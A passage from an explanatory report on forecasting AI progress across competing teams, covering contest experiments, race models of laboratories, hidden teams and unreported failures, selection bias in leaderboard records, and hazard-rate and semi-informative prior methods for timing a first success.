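| Distinct approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best score, out of 100 | 71 | 83 | 100 |

Sharing reduced both effort and variety, but the group that shared throughout wrote the best program. Its active members reported working 10.0 hours on average, compared with 14.1 hours in the group without sharing, though only 60% of participants answered the survey on hours worked. The members who shared spent part of their time studying other people's programs and concentrated on the approaches that had scored well. The group without sharing explored more approaches but also put a lot of work into poor ones.

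Uncoordinated laboratories resemble the group without sharing. That group submitted more than three times as many programs, but its best score was lower, so the number of attempts can be a misleading measure of a field's progress. A field that stops publishing intermediate results may make more attempts, and more varied ones, while advancing more slowly.

Each group ran only once, so chance could explain some of the difference in the best scores. However, the group that began sharing halfway through fell between the other two on every measure in the table. The prize rules also changed along with the sharing, which may explain some of the lost effort. The problem suited sharing because programmers could improve a solution step by step. Boudreau and Lakhani warned that sharing could lead everyone toward an inferior approach when the best one is less obvious. Some real contests, including the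 Netflix Prize for better film recommendations, have also made intermediate solutions public.

### Eight searchers and sixteen boxes

Rivals can also waste effort by all trying the same thing. *The Shared Discovery Paradox* (Nakajima, 2026) isolates this problem in a model with fixed effort. One of sixteen boxes contains a prize, and each of eight searchers can open one box. Each searcher receives a private clue that names the right box 20% of the time and otherwise names one of the fifteen wrong boxes at random.

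If each searcher follows a private clue, the formula for independent teams gives the group a chance of 1 - 0.8^8, or 83%. The table compares this with other ways of choosing boxes.

| How the searchers choose | Different boxes opened, on average | Chance of finding the prize |
|---|---|---|
| All open the box that the pooled clues favor | 1 | 38% |
| A coordinator without clues assigns different boxes | 8 | 50% |
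| They see the pooled clues and split the prize if several find it | 2.7 | 60% |
| Each follows a private clue | 6.2 | 83% |
| A coordinator with the pooled clues assigns the eight likeliest boxes | 8 | 86% |

Pooling the clues raises the best guess's chance of being right from 20% to 38%. But if all eight searchers act on that guess, seven of them add nothing. They would do better to ignore the clues and open eight different boxes.

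Splitting the prize gives searchers a reason to avoid a crowded box, because a share of a likely prize may be worth less than the whole of a less likely one. They still often pick the same box, since each must choose without knowing what the others will do, and they leave unopened many unlikely boxes that a private clue would have led someone to open. Nakajima also considers a prize that is paid only if exactly one searcher opened the right box. Under that rule, every stable arrangement in which searchers don't choose at random matches the coordinator's result.

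Even partial agreement lowers the group's chance of success in this model. The chance falls from 83% to 79% if one searcher abandons a private clue and follows the pooled guess, and to 64% if four do. At least one private clue always points to the favored box, so a searcher who switches to that box adds no new one and may leave another unopened.

Copying has a similar effect. Suppose each searcher has a 50% chance of repeating a common clue, which, like any other clue, is right 20% of the time. The chance that at least one searcher finds the prize then falls from 83% to 66%, and the effective number of searchers falls from 8 to 4.8. If everyone repeats the common clue, the chance is 20%. In Nakajima's own version, a coordinator becomes more valuable as copying increases. When the chance of copying exceeds 79%, searchers who split a prize do better than those who follow their clues, because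 the competition spreads them out.

AI laboratories fall somewhere between these cases. They read many of the same papers and see which methods have worked for others, but they also have private results and hunches. The 83% figure applies only if they act on that private information. The model also assumes weak evidence. If there were far more searchers and boxes, and each clue were still right 20% of the time, the pooled guess would almost certainly be correct, so agreement would do no harm.

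Oyama, Sakurai and Kashima (2026), in *MACC*, describe how the same waste arises in science. Researchers get credit for being first, so they have a reason to withhold their results, and several groups end up testing the same hypothesis. Oyama and colleagues expect large numbers of AI agents to make this duplication worse unless the agents can see what others have tried. They propose a shared workspace to prevent it but have no data on how much duplication occurs.

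### Why rivals may speed one another up

The software contests had a fixed time limit, whereas a race ends as soon as one competitor succeeds. Economists have modeled such races since the 1970s as patent races, in which several firms pursue the same invention and the first to succeed takes the prize.

In these models, each new rival gives every firm a reason to spend more on speed. Let V be the value of the prize and W the value of still being in the race without having won. A firm that succeeds today gets V but gives up W, so it gains V - W. When a firm has few rivals, W is high because the firm may well win later if it fails today. Each new rival makes a later win less likely, which lowers W and raises the gain from succeeding now.

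This argument depends on firms paying for research as they go and stopping once one of them wins. If each firm instead pays for its speed at the start, for example by building a data center of a certain size, it spends that money whether or not it wins, and each extra rival makes winning less likely. Beyond two firms, each new rival then makes the others invest less.

The table shows both cases in a simple example. Each team has a constant hazard rate, which is its chance per month of succeeding if it hasn't already, and doubling that rate quadruples the cost. The teams are independent and don't discount future money. With two teams, the first success takes 24 months on average.

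| Number of teams | Effort unchanged | Teams pay month by month | Teams pay at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.0 months | 24.0 months | 24.0 months |
| 3 | 16.0 months | 13.3 months | 17.0 months |
| 4 | 12.0 months | 9.3 months | 13.9 months |
| 5 | 9.6 months | 7.2 months | 12.0 months |

The first success comes sooner in every column as teams are added, because more teams are trying. Adding a third team raises each team's hazard rate by 20% when teams pay month by month, but lowers it by 6% when they pay at the start. AI laboratories do both, since they commit large sums to data centers in advance but can later decide how much of their computing power to use for research.

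The example also assumes that nobody is ahead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) notes that other race models let firms observe their rivals' progress and respond to it. In those models, a firm that has fallen behind may leap past the leader, but it may also become discouraged. A visible lead can therefore reduce the number of serious competitors, even if none announces that it has given up. But laboratories often keep their best systems private for a time, and a team that doesn't know it is behind has less reason to stop.

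### Gan's model of racing laboratories

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies the theory of races to AI. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. A larger share helps the laboratory reach the end of this period sooner and improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but it also increases the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out what every laboratory stands to gain.

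| Number of laboratories | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Length of the takeoff period |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 months |
| 3 | 50% | 18.0 months |
| 4 | 95% | 14.6 months |
| 5 | 95% | 14.6 months |

The 18 months for three laboratories is an input that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan describes the targets in that example as judgments. Gan also assumed that laboratories moving at this speed spend half their computing power on capability research. Gan then set the strength of the contest (how much an earlier finish improves a laboratory's chance of winning the prize) so that three laboratories would choose that share.

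The 14.6 months also depends on the assumption that every laboratory spends 5% of its computing power on safety, which leaves at most 95% for capability research. Four laboratories already reach that limit, so a fifth can't speed them up further.

Gan also assumed that computing power doubles every six months, that the prize makes up half of the industry's value when there are three laboratories, and that quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles the pace of progress. The strength of the contest affects the takeoff period about as much as the number of laboratories does. With three laboratories, halving the strength of the contest lengthens the period to 29.4 months, and doubling it shortens the period to 14.6 months.

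The whole difference between 27.7 and 14.6 months comes from changes in effort. The model contains no parallel-path effect, because the laboratories are identical, nothing about their progress is random, and they all finish on the same date.

Laboratories make most of that extra effort because each one adds less danger by hurrying when there are more of them. Gan assumes that each of N laboratories contributes one Nth of the total hazard, so with four laboratories instead of two, the same increase in one laboratory's research adds only half as much danger. The reward for speed changes much less. Gan's formulas imply that finishing a month earlier raises the expected value of a laboratory's stake by about 2.5% with two laboratories, 2.8% with three and 2.7% with four.

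Gan also considers the case in which each laboratory's contribution to the danger stays the same when others join. The pressure to race is then greatest with three laboratories and falls with a fourth and fifth, so the laboratories may spend a smaller share of their computing power on research. The finding that more laboratories always race harder therefore depends on an assumption about where the danger comes from.

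In Gan's model of open source, if every laboratory publishes its findings immediately, none can get ahead, and research falls to the level that would be best for the laboratories as a group. The takeoff period then lasts 69 months instead of 18. In Boudreau and Lakhani's experiment, the group that shared also put in less effort, but it produced a better result. The results differ partly because Gan assumes that shared research advances at the pace set by the average laboratory's effort, which leaves out the gain from combining different people's discoveries.

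### Why the contests and the race models disagree

Extra rivals reduced performance in the software contests but increase effort in Gan's main case. One reason is that the downside of effort is different. A programmer alone bears the strain of concentrating for 75 minutes, win or lose, and an extra rival makes that effort less likely to be rewarded. This resembles the patent race in which firms pay at the start. In Gan's main case, the downside of speed is a shared danger, and each laboratory adds less to it when there are more laboratories.

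The number of competitors matters too. In a textbook contest, each competitor's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If the prize is worth 100, a single competitor has no reason to spend anything, two spend 25 each, three about 22, fifteen about 6, and twenty a little under 5. The first rival therefore raises effort per competitor, and later ones reduce it. Boudreau and colleagues compared rooms of 15 to 20 people, a range in which the model predicts that each person's effort falls as the room grows, while Gan compared two to five laboratories. A forecaster shouldn't apply Boudreau's result to the arrival of a second laboratory, or assume from Gan's result that a twentieth would make the others hurry.

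Boudreau and colleagues observed thousands of real contests, though the tasks were small. Gan's figures are derived from a set of assumptions, and nobody has tested them against how laboratories change their spending when a rival appears. Even the direction of the incentive effect is therefore uncertain for a forecast about a few large laboratories.

### Multiplying progress by the number of teams

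Multiplying one team's estimated rate of progress by the number of teams gives a correct forecast only if every team brings new resources, works as hard as it would without rivals, and tries something no other team is trying.

In the software contests, going from 15 to 20 competitors added a third more attempts and left the best score about the same. In Gan's model, a third laboratory raises the average pace of the takeoff period by 54%, which is coincidentally close to the 50% expected if pace were proportional to the number of laboratories. A fourth raises it by 23%, compared with a proportional increase of 33%, and a fifth doesn't raise it at all.

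Multiplying one laboratory's pace by the number of laboratories would overstate their combined progress, even if they pooled everything they had. If quadrupling research computing power only doubles the pace, as Gan assumes, three equal laboratories that combined their computing power would advance 1.7 times as fast as one, and ten would advance 3.2 times as fast. Laboratories that work separately also repeat some of each other's experiments, so their combined progress should be slower still.

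Duplication can matter more than effort. Suppose ten teams each have a 10% chance of success before five more join.

| What happens when five teams join ten | Field-level chance |
|---|---|
| They use new methods, and nobody's effort changes | 79% |
| They use new methods, and every team's chance falls to 9.2% | 76% |
| They use new methods, and every team's chance rises to 12% | 85% |
| Each copies an existing team and succeeds only if that team does | 65% |

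The fall to 9.2% matches the 8% decline in average scores between contest rooms of 15 and 20 people. The rise to 12% matches the 20% increase in the patent-race example when a third firm joins. Neither figure is an estimate for AI laboratories, but either one changes the forecast much less than complete duplication, which leaves it at the original 65%. So when a new team enters, a forecaster should first find out whether it is trying a different method.

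The forecaster should also check where the new team's staff and computing power come from. Gan gives every new laboratory its own computing power, so each addition increases the industry's total. A real laboratory may instead hire researchers from its rivals or buy chips the rivals would have used. This lowers the rivals' chances even if they work as hard as before.

A past trend in the frontier, the best result that any team has reached, already reflects the effort, duplication and discouragement of all the teams competing at the time. Forecasters who extend that trend need to apply these corrections only if they expect the number of teams or the teams' behavior to change.

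## How do hidden teams and unreported attempts distort a forecast?

To forecast progress across a whole field, forecasters need to know how many teams there are and what they have tried, but they rarely know either in full. Some teams work in secret. Others are well known but report only their successes, or only the best of many scores. Forecasters underestimate progress when they overlook secret teams and usually overestimate it when they overlook failures.

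### An uncertain number of teams

In the earlier example, ten independent teams with a 10% chance each had a 65% chance of at least one success. Now suppose the forecaster doesn't know how many teams there are and thinks two and eighteen are equally likely. The average is still ten, but the forecast falls to 52%, halfway between the 19% chance of at least one success with two teams and the 85% chance with eighteen.

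The forecast falls because each extra team adds less than the one before. Going from ten teams to eighteen raises the field-level chance by 20 percentage points, while going from ten to two lowers it by 46. A forecaster should therefore calculate the chance for each possible number of teams and average the results, weighted by how likely each number is, instead of putting the average number of teams into the formula.

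| Possible numbers of teams, equally likely | Field-level chance |
|---|---|
| Exactly 10 | 65% |
| 8 or 12 | 64% |
| 5 or 15 | 60% |
| 2 or 18 | 52% |
| 0 or 20 | 44% |

Being unsure of the number of teams by one or two barely changes the forecast. Even wider uncertainty has little effect when each team's chance of success is very small. If each team has a 1% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.6% with ten teams, and 9.3% if two and eighteen teams are equally likely.

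A missed deadline is evidence that fewer teams are trying. Suppose two teams and eighteen teams are equally likely, and each team independently has a 10% chance of succeeding by the deadline. If no team succeeds, the probability that there are only two rises from 50% to 84%, because eighteen teams would probably have produced a success. This evidence is weaker if a successful team might keep its result secret.

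### Teams missing from the list

Counting only the known teams leads to the opposite error. Suppose there are ten known teams and four secret ones, each with a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one team succeeds is then 77% rather than 65%, and if any team succeeds, there is a 29% chance that a secret team is first. If the forecaster instead thinks zero and eight secret teams are equally likely, the forecast should be 75%. In this example, leaving out the secret teams lowers the forecast by at least 10 points, while uncertainty about their number lowers it by only 2.

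A secret team was the first to develop public-key cryptography, and the public didn't find out for 24 years. Two people who wanted to exchange secret messages used to need a shared secret key. With a public-key method, anyone can encrypt a message using a key that the recipient has published, but only the recipient can decrypt it. American academics first announced the idea and practical methods for it in 1976 and 1977. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* recounts that three employees of the British intelligence agency GCHQ had already developed such methods.

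| | In secret at GCHQ | In public |
|---|---|---|
| The idea that such a method is possible | James Ellis, January 1970 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, 1976 |
| The method now called RSA | Clifford Cocks, November 1973 | Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, 1977 |
| The method now called Diffie-Hellman | Malcolm Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 |

The dates of Ellis's and Cocks's reports come from a list of references on Safari Books Online. Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* calls Ellis's scheme completely impractical, but Cocks's essentially the same as RSA. GCHQ began to publish the papers only in December 1997. On the 16th, Blaze's *secret history of the development of PK crypto* (1997) told a mailing list of cryptographers about Ellis's account. Schneier reports that experts believe GCHQ's claims, and Times Higher Education's *Going to war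 over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepts that the British invented the method in parallel.

Someone who predicted in 1972 that a team would find a workable public-key method by the end of 1973 would have been right, but the forecast would have looked wrong until the secret success was disclosed in 1997. A forecasting question therefore has to specify whether it is about when a capability will exist or when the public will learn of it. The secrecy also misled anyone who used past inventions to estimate how long such work takes, because the first publicly known success came about three years after the actual one. Nobody can tell how common such cases are, since we learn only of those that someone later discloses.

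### OpenAI's unreleased model

A well-known team can also make progress in secret. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced new results from an unreleased model, in 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. A forecaster who had tested only public models would have counted OpenAI as a team but underestimated its chance of success.

OpenAI has several times reported results from models it had not yet released. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* mentions a result that an unreleased model produced in May 2026. The ten results themselves, published around August 1, came from an internal version of GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) dates that model's release to early September, about five weeks later, and also reports that Anthropic and Google have announced advances in mathematics. Tests of public models can therefore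 lag behind what the leading laboratories can do, and the delay varies.

It is still unclear how much of the October release is correct. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined it four days later in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. For 42%, it supplied a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Someone still has to confirm that each Lean statement matches the original problem, and Leech and colleagues reported that nobody had yet done so.

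OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, as Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch he suspects there are more errors. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, an OpenAI representative said the company had published about half of the results without fully verifying them.

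One of the most important results, about the Riemann zeta function, has better support. The function describes how prime numbers are distributed, and the result rules out zeros in a region where mathematicians had never been able to before. Leech and colleagues note that someone else has repeated the Lean check. The formal statement is only nine lines long and uses a standard definition, so it is unlikely to differ from the intended theorem.

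Some doubts remained a month after OpenAI's September solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the argument in the paper, although Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. On October 26, OpenAI also claimed to have proved that Yang-Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, is mathematically sound. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decided what to do with it.

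These doubts matter more for a forecast about a particular problem, which depends on a single proof, than for a forecast that an AI system will solve at least one long-standing problem. The broader forecast needs only one of the roughly 156 results with complete Lean proofs to hold up. The Yang-Mills claim can't yet settle any question that requires a published proof to resolve.

Companies also announce successes that haven't happened. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found the solutions in existing papers. Forecasters who allow for secret successes should also allow for false claims of success.

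### Failures that nobody reports

Readers can't calculate a success rate from a list of successes unless they also know the number of attempts. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out that this number was missing from OpenAI's August announcement. The company claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each of the ten problems it solved, but it didn't disclose how many others it had tried without success. Its success rate would be 50% if it had tried twenty problems in total, but 1% if it had tried a thousand.

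For the October release, OpenAI did disclose that it had posed about 4,000 problems to the model. It had results for 372 of them, or about 9%, and claimed to have completely solved about 6%. Leech and colleagues compare the 9% with a rate of 45% in an earlier announcement. The earlier problems may have been easier, so the lower rate doesn't mean the model had got worse. But a forecaster who applied the 45% rate to the later set would have expected about 1,800 results.

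Even the 9% reflects some selection. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI published the results it considered significant enough. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that an advisory panel of mathematicians has recommended that AI companies also disclose how they choose problems.

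### Luck in a record score

A record score is the highest of many results, so part of it is usually luck. Because a test has a limited number of questions, a system can score higher or lower than its true accuracy. The system that comes first is likely to be one that scored higher.

*Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (Møllersen and Holsbø, 2023) illustrates this with programs that predict coin flips. No program can be right more than half the time on average, and a single program has a 0.02% chance of predicting at least 18 of 20 flips correctly. But if 1,000 independent programs try, there is an 18% chance that at least one will succeed. The calculation is the same as for the field-level chance, except that the "success" is pure luck.

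In one example, 1,000 classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories) are tested on 3,000 cases. Each has a true accuracy of 90%, but the highest score is 91.73% on average. This average rises with the number of classifiers and falls with the size of the test.

| Classifiers, each 90% accurate | Test cases | Average record |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,000 | 91.35% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 91.73% |
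| 5,000 | 3,000 | 91.96% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 92.94% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 90.96% |

In the main example, a forecasting question about whether the record would pass 91% would almost certainly resolve yes, even though no classifier is that accurate. Lucky records can also hide real progress. A new classifier with a true accuracy of 91.1% would be a significant improvement by the usual statistical standard, but would have only a 10% chance of reaching the average record.

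The bias is smaller when classifiers are similar, because they tend to get the same cases right. With a level of similarity based on leading image-recognition models, the average record in the main example falls to 91.4%. Møllersen and Holsbø suggest that records are therefore less inflated in mature fields, where most teams use variants of the same model, than in young ones.

They also estimated the bias in three contests on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. They moved all the scores toward a common value until the best score in simulated contests matched the actual record on average. In a contest to predict obesity risk, this reduced the best accuracy from 91.16% to 90.50%, and about a quarter of the 3,558 teams had scored above that. In a contest to identify diseases of cassava plants, the winner was so far ahead that luck was unlikely to explain the lead.

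The correction was largest in a contest to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, where it lowered the winning score from 0.949 to 0.899. The score measures how often a program ranks a melanoma above a harmless lesion, and it was imprecise because fewer than 2% of the images showed melanomas. The correction is probably too large, because almost two-thirds of the teams scored above 0.899. If 0.899 were the best program's true score and errors were independent, no more than about half the teams should have scored above it. Møllersen and Holsbø acknowledge that assuming independence exaggerates the bias.

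### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Companies can also choose which score to publish before the public sees any result. On the website Chatbot Arena, users vote for the better of two answers from anonymous AI models, and the votes determine each model's rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many versions of a model there privately and published a score only for the version they preferred. The researchers sampled comparisons between January and March 2025 and identified 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google.

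To measure the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097. The researchers also simulated the advantage of testing more versions, but they give inconsistent figures, about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

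LMArena, the site's operator, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions' ratings would vary. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A model with an 11-point advantage would win about 52% of comparisons, and one with a 50-point advantage would win about 57%. LMArena also noted that the identical copies' ratings had overlapping margins of error, and that any company could test several versions if the site had capacity. It planned to mark a rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in if more than ten versions had been privately tested at the same time.

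Much of the disagreement is about what counts as bias. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note defending the site, points out that one version may score higher than another because users really prefer it or because it was lucky, and that the simulation combined the two. As LMArena argued, new votes on the released model remove the luck, but they don't show how many versions the company tried or how badly the others did. In response to LMArena's first reply, Willison objected that the unpublished scores would help people judge how well a company is doing. Without them, a company that needed 27 attempts to reach a rating looks the same as one that needed two.

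A high rating may also belong to a model that the public can't use. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customized to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena then added the publicly available version to the site. A score is most useful for forecasting when outsiders can identify the exact model and retest it on new questions.

### What forecasters can observe instead

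Job advertisements and staff moves can reveal that a team is working on a goal before it publishes anything, but they reveal little about its progress. Purchases of chips and electricity can help a forecaster count the serious teams if a capability requires a very large computer, but they are less useful when an attempt is cheap. For example, the average result in OpenAI's October release used as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000.

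Attempts can also be too short for outsiders to notice. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to solve the Navier-Stokes problem and another 17 to formalize and verify the solution. Building the model took far more computing power than running it did, so a forecaster who tracks computing purchases may learn which companies can make such attempts, but not which problems they choose.

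Contests with registered entries are more informative because they can show how many attempts failed as well as how many succeeded. In First Proof, a challenge in early 2026, eleven mathematicians gave AI systems a week to solve ten unpublished research problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that the company ran an internal model on all ten. It claimed six solutions but later withdrew one, leaving at least five that were probably correct, as eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* reports. That gives a success rate of about 50%, whereas the ten successes that OpenAI announced in August give no rate. Even in a contest, teams can hide their failures by staying silent unless organizers require them to register in advance and publish every result.

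Researchers often post papers before peer review. These preprints show who is working on a problem and which methods they use, but usually only after the work has succeeded. A team that stops posting may have given up, or it may have found something it wants to keep private. GCHQ's cryptographers wrote only internal reports, as O'Reilly notes, so a search of the published literature would have missed them.

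Comparing two lists of teams can give a rough estimate of how many are missing from both. Suppose job advertisements reveal twelve teams and contest entries reveal ten, with six teams on both lists. The contest list contains half of the teams that advertised jobs. If it also contains half of all teams, there are about twenty in total, four more than the sixteen that appear on at least one list. If each team has an independent 10% chance of success, including those four raises the chance that at least one team succeeds from 81% to 88%. The estimate assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make a team more or less likely to appear on the other. Secretive teams avoid both, so the true number is probably higher.

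Abandoned projects are harder to find than active ones, but they can change a forecast a lot. In the earlier example, where the goal had a 50% chance of being within reach, one failure lowered that chance to 37.5%, and three lowered it to 18%. A forecaster who heard of only one of the three failures would therefore give an estimate about twice as high as one who knew of all three. Signs of an abandoned project include departing staff, contest entrants who never submit anything, and public code that nobody has updated for months. Former employees may be able to explain what went wrong. A project that goes quiet may instead have moved into a secret program, so the forecaster should estimate the chance that it is still active before removing it from the list.

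## How do forecasters estimate the date of the first success?

The formula for the field-level chance needs a fixed date. To estimate when the first success will come, a forecaster can treat each team's success as an event that may happen at any moment, then calculate how long the earliest one is likely to take.

### Adding the teams' hazard rates

Suppose ten independent teams each have a constant hazard rate of 5% a year. The chance that one of them still hasn't succeeded after t years is e^(-0.05t), where e is about 2.718. Statisticians call this the survival function. The field has no success only if all ten teams have none, so we multiply their survival functions:

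S(t) = e^(-0.05t) × e^(-0.05t) × … = e^(-0.5t).

Multiplying the functions adds the exponents, so the wait for the first success is the same as for a single team with a hazard rate of 50% a year. If the teams' rates are λ1 to λn, the general formula is

S(t) = e^(-(λ1 + λ2 + … + λn)t).

The chance that some team has succeeded reaches 50% when S(t) falls to one half, after ln 2 / 0.5 = 1.4 years. It reaches 95% after ln 20 / 0.5 = 6.0 years. For one of these teams working alone, the chance of success would reach 50% after 13.9 years and 95% after 60 years.

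A hazard rate of 50% a year gives a 39% chance of success in the first year, not 50%, because the rate applies only while nobody has succeeded. A forecaster can convert a team's chance p of succeeding within T years into a hazard rate by calculating -ln(1 - p) / T. For example, a 22% chance within five years corresponds to a hazard rate of about 5% a year.

The same method works when teams have unequal rates, because the wait depends only on the total. If one team has a rate of 30% and nine others have a combined rate of 20%, the total is 50%, and the wait is the same as for ten teams at 5% each. Each team's chance of being first is its share of the total, so the strongest team has a 60% chance.

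When the rates change over time, the forecaster adds them up year by year. If every team's hazard rate starts at 5% and doubles each year instead of staying constant, the median wait falls from 1.4 years to just under one, and the 95% point falls from 6.0 years to 2.4.

### When nobody knows how hard the goal is

The 5% is uncertain, and an error in it probably affects all ten teams in the same direction, since teams that work separately often meet the same obstacles. We can represent this shared error with a multiplier, M, that scales every team's hazard rate. If M is 2, the goal is easier than expected and every team's rate is 10%, while if M is 0.1, the rate is 0.5%.

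Suppose M follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The average hazard rate is still 5%, but there is about a one in ten chance that the goal is more than ten times as hard as the average rate suggests. For a known M, the survival function is e^(-0.5Mt). Averaging this over all possible values of M gives

S(t) = 1 / (1 + 0.5t).

| Years from now | Chance of a first success if the hazard rates are known | Chance if one unknown multiplier scales them all |
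|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 33% |
| 2 | 63% | 50% |
| 5 | 92% | 71% |
| 10 | 99% | 83% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 91% |
| 38 | over 99.9% | 95% |

The median wait rises only from 1.4 years to 2, but the 95th percentile rises from 6 years to 38. The average wait is infinite because a few very hard goals dominate it. A forecaster should therefore report the median and other percentiles instead.

Shared difficulty also means that the longer the teams go without a success, the longer the forecaster's estimate of the remaining wait becomes. With known hazard rates, the median further wait is always 1.4 years, however long the teams have been trying. With the unknown multiplier, the median is two years plus the time already passed, so after five years without a success it is about seven more years.

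The effective number of teams therefore depends on the length of the forecast period. The ten teams are equivalent to 7.3 independent ones over two years but only 2.8 over 38 years, because by then a lack of success would almost certainly mean that the goal is hard for everyone.

The exponential distribution is convenient, but it isn't based on measurements. A forecaster with good reason to think the difficulty lies within a narrow range should use a narrower distribution, which will bring the 95% point closer to six years.

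### When success takes several ideas

With a constant hazard rate, a team is as likely to succeed in its first month as in its fiftieth. This is unrealistic if the goal takes several discoveries. The futures researcher Anders Sandberg models that case in a blog post, *Adding cooks to the broth*. Reaching the goal takes k key ideas, and a researcher has such ideas at an average rate of λ a year. The total wait is the sum of k separate waits, and it averages k/λ years. The chance that the researcher still has too few ideas after t years is

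S(t) = e^(-λt) × (1 + λt + (λt)²/2! + … + (λt)^(k-1)/(k-1)!).

The terms in the brackets cover the cases where the researcher has had no ideas, one idea, and so on up to k - 1 ideas. If N equally good researchers pool their ideas, Nλ replaces λ. The chance of success then depends only on k and on the product of the number of researchers, the rate and the time.

One of Sandberg's examples needs ten ideas within ten years, and each researcher has 0.09 ideas a year. His formula gives the following chances.

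| Researchers who pool their ideas | Chance of success within ten years |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 24 million |
| 2 | 1 in 52,000 |
| 5 | 1.7% |
| 10 | 41% |
| 20 | 98% |

Extra researchers help greatly when a project is unlikely to succeed, but hardly at all when success is nearly certain. Sandberg advises adding people in the first case and managing them better in the second. He notes that the model leaves out the overhead of running a large team, and that some ideas may become possible only after others.

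Uncoordinated teams don't get this benefit, because each has to find all the ideas itself. If Sandberg's ten researchers worked separately, the chance that any of them would have all ten ideas within ten years would be about 1 in 2.4 million, compared with 41% if they pooled their ideas.

The same distinction matters in the ten-team example. In every row of the table below, a single team would take 20 years on average, and we know the hazard rates.

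| What success requires | Median wait for the first success | 95% point |
|---|---|---|
| One idea | 1.4 years | 6.0 years |
| Two ideas, and each team must find both | 4.2 years | 9.9 years |
| Five ideas, and each team must find all five | 8.6 years | 13.7 years |
| Two ideas, and the teams pool them | 1.7 years | 4.7 years |
| Five ideas, and the teams pool them | 1.9 years | 3.7 years |

Having many teams shortens the wait mainly by raising the chance that one of them gets very lucky early. When each team needs five discoveries, a very early success is rare because the same team must get lucky five times. AI laboratories publish some of their ideas and keep others private, so a realistic forecast for them lies between the case where teams share nothing and the case where they share every discovery. If no team could plausibly succeed next month, adding the teams' hazard rates gives a total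 that is too high for the near future.

### Laplace's rule and its faults

Nobody can measure the hazard rate for a goal that no team has reached, but past failures give some information about it. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. His answer amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After m failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next attempt is then 1 / (m + 2).

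Davidson (2021) applied Laplace's rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. AI research is usually said to have begun in 1956, so by the end of 2020 it had gone 64 years without producing AGI. The rule therefore gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in 2021 and about a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

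Davidson rejected this estimate because the same rule, applied in 1956, would have given researchers a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. The estimate also depends on an arbitrary choice of how long each attempt lasts. If each attempt lasts two years instead of one, the chance within the first ten years is 83%, and if each lasts a month, it is 99%.

### Davidson's four inputs

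Davidson replaced Laplace's rule with a more flexible rule with four inputs. He called the result a semi-informative prior because it uses some general knowledge about research but nothing about how AI systems work or how good they are.

The first-trial probability, f, is the chance of success on the first attempt. The number of virtual successes, v, controls how quickly failures lower that chance. The start date determines when to begin counting failures, and the trial definition determines what counts as one attempt. After m failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

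1 / (1/f + m/v).

Laplace's rule is the special case in which f is one half and v is 1. Suppose instead that f is 1 in 100. After 100 failures, the chance falls to 1 in 200 if v is 1, to 1 in 110 if v is 10, and to 1 in 1,100 if v is 0.1. A small v suits a forecaster who thinks the goal will be either very easy or very hard, since early failures are then strong evidence that it is hard. Davidson thought the update was too large with 0.1 virtual successes and too small with 10, and preferred values between 0.5 and 1.

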